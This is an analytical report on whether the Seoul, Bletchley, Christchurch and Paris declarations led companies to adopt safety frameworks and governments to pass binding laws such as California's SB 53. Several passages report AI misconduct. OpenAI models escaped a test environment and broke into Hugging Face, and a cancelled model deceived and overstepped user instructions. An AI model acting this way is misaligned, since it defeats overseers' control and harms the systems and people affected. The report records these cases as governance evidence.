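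It is hard to tell whether Google broke its Seoul commitments. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google may well have done so. They also promised to report publicly on what their models can do and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in assessing them, but they set no deadline for either, so a late model card probably doesn't breach the wording. Calling the model "experimental" is still a weak defence, because the commitments make no exception for experimental releases, and people used the model for three weeks while nobody outside Google could examine its safety tests.

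### How companies revised their frameworks

Companies have changed their frameworks often. METR's archive lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. Some revisions made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. Meta added provisions on loss of control and promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down. The Future of Life Institute also credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

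The Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. But the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are on the public record.

Until April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Under the framework it revised that month, it would consider releasing a "high-risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical-risk" one if a competitor had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). The change for high-risk models was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the new levels describe what a model can do before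 them. The exception for competitors did loosen the framework, since a rival's release does not make OpenAI's own model any safer. The revision also introduced separate reports on how well OpenAI's safeguards work, which was a step towards more openness.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, matched each capability threshold with required safeguards and contained conditions for halting both deployment and development. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the reason Anthropic gave in the new policy, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

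The argument is serious, because a pause by the most careful company could hand the lead to less careful ones, and in early 2026 several signatories had not published a framework. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. The companies knew in Seoul that they had competitors, yet they did not make their promise conditional on what those competitors did. This is close to what Downs and colleagues would predict for a promise that requires a large change in behaviour but carries no penalties.

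Anthropic probably did not break the letter of the Seoul text, since it published its reasons, as the text requires. Other companies have been less careful. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that missing change logs made it hard to tell sensible updates from retreats. A company that loosens its framework without explaining why breaks one of the few procedural rules the signatories agreed on.

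Anthropic maintains that its commitment to safety has not changed. In August 2026 it argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would support a slowdown only if other well-resourced developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute notes that no company has offered to go first.

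### Did OpenAI's framework make it stop?

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, for different reasons. In early August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. This is probably the clearest case so far of a company following its framework even though doing so put it at some disadvantage.

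OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run of this type was still on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. The threshold was only one of the reasons for these measures. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI started tightening security after that incident, before it had announced anything about Astra's level.

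The slowdown was also short. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level and lists stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. The release was consistent with the framework, which allows even a Critical model to be released if the safeguards are good enough, and it was again up to OpenAI to decide whether they were.

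At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had expected the model to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help.

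OpenAI's framework probably did not require this decision. It tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It does not track deception or exceeding instructions. The framework could have applied indirectly, because GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as good at cyberattacks as its predecessor and so would have needed adequate safeguards, which are harder to rely on when a model is deceptive. But OpenAI said publicly that the model did not meet the company's bar for safety, and it did not cite a threshold.

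That standard was partly new, and OpenAI was applying it before it had finished writing it down. In August the company had said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which described its newer practices and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

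The cancellation is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a commercially valuable release for safety reasons, which is what the signatories promised in Seoul. It is weak evidence that the promise had an effect, because OpenAI had a framework before Seoul and went further in this case than the framework required. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling safety concerns. But a company that stops at its own discretion can decide not to stop next time, and nobody outside could then point to a rule it had broken.

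### Chinese signatories and China's own pledges

None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, appears to have published a framework. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed domestic AI Safety Commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess the safety of models before releasing them, to keep testing them afterwards and to fix vulnerabilities promptly. In July 2025 the commitments were expanded to cover the misuse of AI in high-risk fields, and five more companies signed, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

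These pledges overlap with the Seoul commitments on testing, but they appear to include no promise like the Seoul one to set a risk threshold and stop if a model exceeds it. They also do not seem to have led to more disclosure about severe risks. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

Signing in Seoul made no visible difference among the Chinese companies that the Future of Life Institute graded. Zhipu signed and Alibaba did not, but neither has a public framework and both got a D- for this part of the Index. The reviewers attributed those grades largely to Chinese regulation and criticised both companies for deferring to the government. Unlike Alibaba and DeepSeek, Zhipu answered the Institute's survey, so it may be somewhat more open than its domestic competitors.

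The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute that never signed the commitments. It published the framework in July 2025 with the social enterprise Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's development or release. The two organisations meant it as a template for other developers to adopt, and Zhipu could have used it to write the framework it had promised for February 2025.

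## Did the declarations lead to binding law?

The declarations probably helped produce binding law in only one area, the duty of AI developers to have a safety framework. Companies invented these frameworks, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish one, and the EU, California and New York have since added similar duties to their rules. But a California legislator had proposed something similar three months before Seoul. The main laws on terrorist content and product security have other origins.

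A law may match a declaration for three reasons. Legislators may have passed or drafted the law before anyone signed the declaration. They may have borrowed an idea or some wording from the declaration. Or a single event, such as a terrorist attack, may have prompted both. Dates show whether the law came first. If it didn't, researchers have to check preambles, committee changes and earlier drafts to see where legislators got their ideas.

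### Terrorist content

The Christchurch attack prompted both the Call and an Australian law, but the law came first. Australia's parliament passed it on 4 April 2019, 20 days after the attack and almost six weeks before the Paris meeting that launched the Call. The law covers "abhorrent violent material", meaning footage of murder, terrorism, torture, rape and kidnapping that the perpetrators or their accomplices record. A company that does not remove such footage quickly risks a fine of A$10.5 million or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever is higher. When Australia signed the Call in May, it had already gone further than the Call's commitment to "consider appropriate action".

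The European Commission proposed the EU's regulation on terrorist content even earlier, in September 2018, six months before the Christchurch attack. The draft already contained the regulation's best-known rule, which requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an official order. In April 2019, also before the Call, the European Parliament voted to remove a duty to use automated filters. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2021 and has applied it since June 2022, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for persistent failures. Attacks in France and Austria in late 2020 probably did more than the Call to speed up the final negotiations.

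Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain's government also proposed a regulator for online harms before the Call, in April 2019. Parliament passed the resulting Online Safety Act in 2023.

On the day governments signed the Call, the digital rights group Access Now (2019) compared it with the Australian law and the EU proposal. It considered the Call more measured, because the other two "dangerously ignore the potential impact on human rights". But it criticised the Call for not defining terrorist and violent extremist content or "online service providers", and said the signatories should have asked governments to use clear, narrow definitions in any new rules. Without definitions, the Call also gave legislators little wording to copy. The EU based its definition of terrorist content on its own 2017 directive on terrorism.

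New Zealand is the most likely place to find a law that came out of the Christchurch Call, because it founded the Call and legislated afterwards. The government introduced a bill in May 2020, parliament passed it in late 2021, and it took effect in February 2022. The law made it a crime to livestream objectionable content, let the chief censor provisionally classify a publication in an emergency, and let officials order online hosts to take material down. A host that ignores an order can face a penalty of up to NZ$200,000.

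The bill also provided a legal basis for a future government filter to block objectionable websites. A parliamentary committee removed this provision after critics, including InternetNZ, warned about its effects on free expression and on how the internet works. The rest of the bill dealt mainly with problems the attack had exposed, such as the lack of a clear power to order the removal of online material. The bill was consistent with the Call, but the attack alone gave New Zealand good reason to pass it.

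The United States decided to join the Christchurch Call on 7 May 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, but Congress has passed no comparable law on terrorist content. Joining the Call did not change the constitutional protection of speech, which would make such a law difficult.

### Product security

The Paris Call's sixth principle is to make digital products more secure over their whole life, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires much the same by law. Manufacturers must design connected products securely, fix vulnerabilities for a set support period and report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Breaches of the main requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The Act became law in late 2024. Its reporting duties were due to apply from September 2026, and most of the others from December 2027.

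Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the plan for the Act in September 2021, two months before she announced that the EU was joining the Call. The Call could still have influenced the Act, because all the member states had signed it by then. But the Act's preamble appears to refer to the EU's own cybersecurity strategy and to requests from member states and the European Parliament, and not to the Call. The EU had its own reasons to tackle insecure devices, and the Call's single sentence on the subject would not have helped in drafting detailed rules for manufacturers.

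### How a company policy became a legal duty

The safety framework is a better case because its origins are easier to trace. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol and to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The companies made their promises in Seoul that May, so the summit did not give Wiener the idea of turning company practice into law.

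Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill would impose strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The legislators wrote in their findings that such frameworks were already an industry practice among major developers, but that the developers' reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. They credited the industry in general and do not appear to have mentioned Seoul.

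International discussion had more influence on the EU's version. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Negotiators had settled that duty by December 2023, and EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so the Seoul commitments did not influence the Act. The requirement that companies write a framework comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts finished in July 2025, and not from the Act itself. The Act requires the EU's AI Office to take account of international approaches when it organises such codes, and Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report, chaired one of the drafting groups. Most of the leading companies already had a framework that the drafters could study. The Seoul commitments probably had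 some influence on the code, at least by making such frameworks standard across the industry.

New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

The table compares the Seoul promise with the rules that followed. The thresholds for coverage refer to the total number of calculations used to train a model.

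| Rule | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Maximum penalty | In force | Enforcement by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies that signed | Public framework | None | Deadline of February 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Framework to the AI Office; public summary only where needed to manage risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | No known fine |
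| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations with annual revenue over $500 million | Public framework, and a public report on each new frontier model | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Allegations against OpenAI; no known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Public framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Not yet in force |

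The code of practice is voluntary. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, while a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show this by other means. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the code. The EU's rules also require less public disclosure than the Seoul commitments, since a company can share most of what it writes with the AI Office alone.

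SB 53 covers fewer companies than the Seoul commitments. Magic, a small American developer that joined the commitments after the summit, probably falls well below the law's revenue threshold. But a company that SB 53 does cover cannot avoid its duties by deciding, as Mistral apparently has, to publish nothing.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model was written into law less fully than the promise to publish. Companies that sign the EU code agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves. SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but neither ban became law. Under SB 53, a company has to stop only if its own framework requires it to. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish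 Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, which lost some of its safety and liability provisions.

The governments that signed in Seoul were not always the ones that legislated. The US federal government signed the Seoul Declaration but had no comprehensive AI statute as of August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. California and New York passed AI laws although neither had signed a declaration. Those laws followed what companies had done and promised, and no diplomatic commitment by either state required them.

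### California tests its law

SB 53 gives the clearest evidence so far of what changes when a voluntary commitment becomes a legal requirement. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements. The new document commits OpenAI to rating each new model from one to three on four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The EU code lists the same four, so OpenAI probably wrote the document with both sets of rules in mind. The Preparedness Framework does not include loss of control as a category, so the law led OpenAI to make a commitment that its voluntary policy lacked.

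It is less clear that OpenAI kept the commitment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a rating for any of the four risks, although it did assess the models under the Preparedness Framework. The company replied that it was "confident" it had complied, and that the newer document only explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

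SB 53 lets the attorney general take the company to court, whereas the Seoul commitments provided no way to pursue the dispute further. He would still have to show what the framework required, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says of the companies covered that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. The maximum fine is also small for a company of OpenAI's size.

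The law's reporting duty also turned out to be narrow. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, which the law defines largely by death, injury and catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the threshold. Wiener now says the governor should have signed his original bill.

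The state has since pursued OpenAI by another route. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing the state's investigations. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

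Bonta also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance and of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Such claims do not depend on a special AI law, and it is unclear whether the suit relies on SB 53 at all. If the deception claim succeeds, a company that advertises a voluntary safety commitment and ignores it might be liable for misleading the public, even though the commitment itself has no legal force.

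California added to its rules in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent bodies that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits it covers. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws, partly because international standards were still developing. Nine days after signing them, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The Seoul commitments most obviously lacked independent checks, but these two laws mainly regulate the auditors and will take years to have much effect.

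### South Korea's law

South Korea hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and passed a comprehensive AI law, the AI Basic Act, that December. Members of the National Assembly had been working on AI bills for years, and a subcommittee had approved an earlier version in February 2023, so the summit did not start the process, though it may have added some urgency.

The Act took effect in January 2026. It combines support for the AI industry with duties for companies, such as labelling AI-generated content and taking extra care with "high-impact" systems in areas like health care and hiring. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in California, must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry, but they do not have to publish a framework. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the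 government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

The Act has one closer link to the summit, because it gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis, and the leaders said in the Seoul Declaration that they supported creating or expanding such institutes. But on the companies' central promise, South Korea, which hosted the summit, went less far than California, which had no part in it.

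### Could Washington override the states?

A federal law could still override the American state rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to use federal funding as leverage against them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

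Congress has considered several drafts of a federal AI law. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released one in the House of Representatives. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

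Neither the House draft nor the Senate draft appears to have become law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, though it could lead to a federal standard. If Congress does override the state laws, the effect on safety frameworks will depend on the federal replacement. The House draft would replace SB 53 with a similar federal duty. California and New York gave up the power to stop a release, and the Senate draft could restore something like it.

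### Do pledges delay regulation or prepare it?

Critics of voluntary pledges argue that they hinder legislation. A government that has just announced promises can say it is dealing with the problem, and legislators may wait to see whether the promises work. Companies can also cite their voluntary commitments to argue against regulation. OpenAI made a similar argument in August 2025, when it wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

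Britain is the critics' best example, because it hosted the Bletchley summit and still has no law on frontier AI, although its government promised one. Access to models through voluntary agreements may well have made a law seem less urgent. But the British government disliked regulating AI long before Bletchley. Ritchie and colleagues describe a July 2022 policy paper in which it asked regulators to use a light touch and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens. That government might have put off legislation even without a summit. The delay since the 2024 election is harder to explain this way, but concerns about economic growth and relations with Washington are at least as plausible an explanation as the declarations.

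Japan, which signed both the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, is weaker evidence that the declarations led to binding law. It passed an AI law in 2025, but Prabhakar and colleagues note that the law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Japan has long relied on guidance to industry in AI policy, so the declarations are unlikely to explain that choice.

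Defenders of pledges reply that pledges give legislators tested material. A pledge shows which duties companies can carry out and which wording causes trouble, and a company that has voluntarily accepted a duty can less easily call it impossible. SB 53 and the EU code are good evidence for this. When Newsom signed SB 53, sixteen months after Seoul, the largest developers already had frameworks, the main document the law requires. By the time frameworks reached the EU's drafters, outside researchers had also been criticizing them for more than a year.

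Both sides tend to overlook that legislators who start from a voluntary practice may require little more than companies already do. California made publication a legal duty but let each company set its own thresholds, which was also the main weakness of the Seoul text. Judging by Newsom's stated reasons, the more demanding bill, SB 1047, did not fail because of Seoul. But the Seoul commitments offered a milder model that the industry had largely accepted, which made it an obvious compromise.

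Signing the Christchurch Call and the Paris Call did not hold back EU laws on terrorist content and product security. The EU kept negotiating its one-hour rule for removing terrorist content after the Commission had signed the Christchurch Call, and it wrote the Cyber Resilience Act after every member state had signed the Paris Call. But legislators took little from the two texts, which were too vague to be useful as drafts.

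A serious incident may also influence companies more than a pledge does. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It had signed the Seoul commitments more than two years earlier, but had still opposed a law that would make it keep its promise to publish.

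## Which institutional features went with real national action?

Governments and companies mostly kept the promises that required little of them and that someone in their own country already wanted. They kept far fewer of the promises that would have limited what they or their leading firms could do. Deadlines, secretariats and reporting duties helped outsiders see what signatories had done, but there is only weak evidence that these features made signatories do more.

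### Eight features and six declarations

Eight features could plausibly help signatories act on a declaration:

1. A specific deliverable: the text names a document, body or procedure, so an outsider can tell whether it exists.
2. A deadline: the text gives a date, or an event with a date, by which the deliverable is due.
3. A named addressee: readers can tell which signatory has to act. A promise that all supporters will "work together" does not qualify.
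4. A funded permanent secretariat: the money for its staff does not depend on one government or on donations.
5. Regular reporting by named officials: each signatory has appointed someone who reports on a schedule.
6. Independent evaluation: a body that can publish without the signatories' consent assesses them one by one.
7. Domestic demand: a ministry, parliament, industry or campaign already wanted the measure and left a trace, such as a bill or a budget line. For a company, the equivalent is pressure from customers or legislators.
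8. A low cost of complying: the signatory can act without spending heavily, restricting its own agencies or putting its companies at a disadvantage.

The table scores each declaration as it stood in late 2026, including features that signatories or outsiders added later.

| Feature | Paris Call | Christchurch Call | OECD AI Principles | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul government texts | Seoul company commitments |
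|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific deliverable | No: general principles | Partly: crisis processes, company reports | Partly: policy reviews, indicators | Partly: a research network | Partly: institutes or similar bodies, threshold proposals | Yes: a safety framework |
| Deadline | Only for two meetings | No | Only for the committee's report | Only for the next meeting | Only for thresholds | Yes: February 2025 |
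| Named addressee | No | Yes: governments, companies or both | Yes: governments | Partly: governments as a group | Partly: governments as a group | Yes: each company |
| Permanent secretariat | Partly: French ministry, then the Paris Peace Forum | Partly: New Zealand unit, then a foundation that relies on donors | Yes: OECD staff | Only for the scientific report | No | No |
| Regular reporting | No: one invitation | Partly: companies only | Yes: contact points, twice a year | No | No: an intention without a schedule | Partly: no schedule |
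| Independent evaluation | No | Partly: once, with individual reports withheld | Partly: outside country ratings | No | No | Yes: several outside groups |
| Domestic demand | Weak | Strong after the attack | Strong for investment in AI | Strong for testing expertise | Strong for institutes, weak for thresholds | Some: legislators were drafting similar duties |
| Low cost | Mostly | For protocols, less so for algorithms | For strategies, less so for accountability | Yes | For institutes, not for thresholds | For publishing, not for halting a model |
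| What followed | Guides and recommendations, almost no national action | Joint protocols, little by governments other than the founders | Many policies, few of them traceable to the Principles; a shared legal definition | Institutes and a scientific report | More institutes and a network, no thresholds | Frameworks from 12 of 20 companies, few usable thresholds |

Six cases cannot establish causes, because there are more features than declarations and several features always occur together. For instance, only the OECD has both a permanent secretariat and regular reporting by named officials, so nobody can separate the effect of one from the other, or of either from the wealth of the OECD's members. The scores for demand and cost also involve hindsight, because a promise tends to look easy to keep once governments have kept it.

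The table is more useful for ruling out simple rules about which features lead to action. The Bletchley Declaration has almost none of the formal features, yet a good deal of new government activity followed it, so governments evidently do not need a secretariat or a deadline to act. The OECD Principles have more of these features than any other government declaration, but much of what adherents reported had begun earlier or had other causes.

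### Kept and unkept promises from the same signatories

A better comparison is between two promises that the same signatories made at the same time. Most other comparisons have a selection problem, because the governments that signed may already have been keener to act. That cannot explain the difference if the same signatories kept one promise and not the other.

| Promise | Result | Deadline | Could a signatory do it alone? | Cost to the signatory |
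|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: create or expand safety institutes | Mostly kept | None | Yes | A modest budget |
| Seoul: develop proposals on shared risk thresholds | No thresholds agreed | February 2025 | No | Possible limits on home companies |
| Seoul companies: publish a framework | 12 of 20 by December 2025 | February 2025 | Yes | Staff time |
| Seoul companies: set thresholds that others can check | Rarely kept | February 2025 | Yes | Possibly a cancelled release |
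| Christchurch: build a rapid joint response to attacks | Kept | None | No | Small |
| Christchurch: review recommendation algorithms | Little visible progress | None | Yes | Possible changes to a core product |

The ten countries that joined the Seoul Declaration also joined the Ministerial Statement the next day. At least eight now have an institute, but there is no sign that they have agreed on any threshold. Only the threshold promise had a target date, so a date was clearly not enough to secure agreement. Each government could set up an institute by itself, but a shared threshold needed many governments to agree.

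The companies' promises to publish frameworks and to set usable thresholds had the same deadline and the same addressees. Anyone can see that a company has not published a framework, but it takes an expert to show that a threshold is too vague to apply. A precise threshold may also block one of the company's releases.

The Christchurch Call's signatories set no deadline for writing attack-response protocols or for reviewing algorithms. They were clearer about who should review algorithms (the companies) than about who should organise the response to an attack (everyone). Yet the protocols exist, while outsiders know little about the algorithms. A protocol protects platforms from another public embarrassment, whereas recommendation systems are central to their business. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because outsiders could not assess the companies' work on their algorithms.

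In all three pairs, the promise that was kept demanded less of signatories than the one that was not, and none of the other features separates all three pairs. Being able to act alone does not explain the difference, because the crisis protocols required cooperation and succeeded, while companies could have written precise thresholds on their own and mostly did not. The OECD Principles fit the same pattern, since legislators copied the definition of an AI system, which saved them work, but did much less about accountability.

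This is still only a handful of promises, chosen for comparison because their results differed. The pairs also cannot show whether a secretariat, reporting or evaluation helps, because these were much the same for both promises in each pair.

### Thirty parts of one company pledge

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 allow the same kind of comparison across many more promises, because Wang and colleagues scored the same 16 companies on all 30 of their indicators.

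The four indicators on sharing information show how compliance fell as the promise became more demanding:

| Part of the promise | Companies with public evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 44% |
| Share non-public information with the government | 12.5% |

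All 16 companies earned the first point by joining a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute ran. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the last point, through their testing agreements with the institute. Every company also described what its models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market incentives, since capabilities help sell a product.

Cost doesn't explain every result. Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, although a large company can easily afford such a programme and has good reason to advertise it. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, although doing so would hardly threaten its business. Some companies may have neglected promises that nobody was asking about.

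Addressing a commitment to the wrong companies can also distort the results. Labelling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, but companies that didn't make models for generating them got those points automatically. The eight companies that did averaged 84%. Some companies had promised to protect model weights although they largely did not develop models. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend writing commitments for specific companies or for one stage of the supply chain.

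Vague wording also made scoring harder. Two researchers scored every company independently and at first agreed on 76% of the scores. They traced much of the disagreement to the text of the commitments.

Companies that belonged to an industry body also scored higher. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum publishes technical guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped. But its members were the leading developers, with the most staff and public attention, and all except Amazon and Meta founded it in the month they signed. The most likely explanation is that the companies best able to comply were also the ones that joined.

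### What goes with compliance at the G7 and G20

Researchers have scored enough G7 and G20 summit promises to look for patterns statistically. In *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, Kirton and Rapson analysed 5,407 scores of individual members on 277 promises from 2008 to 2018. They estimated how compliance varied with each feature, holding constant the other features, national income and the year.

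Promises with firm wording, such as "pledge", scored about 12% higher than those with weaker wording, such as "support" or "should". Promises on a subject that G20 ministers had also met to discuss scored about 4% higher, but promises that named a specific date scored about 15% lower.

Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, repeated the exercise with 7,940 scores from the G20 and 5,994 from the G7. The G20 scores overlap with the earlier ones, so the two studies' agreement is not independent confirmation. Rapson and Kirton describe their results as changes in the probability of compliance, but some of the increases are above 100%, so they are almost certainly changes in the *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that reading, their G20 results can be converted into ordinary percentages, starting from the 54% of promises that members fully kept.

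| Feature | Reported change | Implied chance of full compliance, from a start of 54% |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers meet before the summit | +55% | 65% |
| Ministers meet after the summit | +49% | 64% |
| The member hosts the summit | +46% | 63% |
| The promise has firmer wording | +37% | 62% |
| The promise covers several years | −37% | 43% |
| The promise names a date | −40% | 41% |
| The promise mentions a sum of money | −55% | 35% |

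Deadlines probably do not cause governments to fail. Leaders may attach dates and sums to more demanding promises, and a coder can record a failure when a government misses a date but not when the promise has no date. Kirton and Rapson accept that a date makes compliance harder and that leaders may want one anyway. A later review, *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026), associates short deadlines with better compliance on climate, and deadlines in general with better compliance on reform of international financial institutions. Deadlines may therefore work in some fields and not in others.

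The result for ministerial meetings is the closest these studies come to evidence that follow-up matters. At the G7, creating an official body on the same subject was also associated with 22% better odds. Regular meetings may help officials share information and remind them of what their leaders signed. But governments also hold meetings on subjects they already care about, and Kirton and Rapson warn against treating the effects as definitely causal.

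All the features together, including economic conditions, accounted for only 7.3% of the variation in G7 compliance and 8.3% in G20 compliance. The rest reflects unmeasured factors or chance. The earlier study had a similarly low figure. Although Kirton and Rapson recommend better-designed promises, they suggested in that study that leaders may act largely independently of what they promise at summits. This suggests that drafting a text well matters much less than what a government already wanted to do.

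### High scores for AI promises

In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) puts average compliance with G7 promises on AI since 2018 at 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But the AI average covers only four of well over 50 promises, and one of those four, which scored 100%, was to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI".

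In 2023, G20 leaders promised to work together to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave every member full marks, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how a government could have failed to keep this promise. The Bletchley Declaration contains many similar phrases and would probably do well under the same method.

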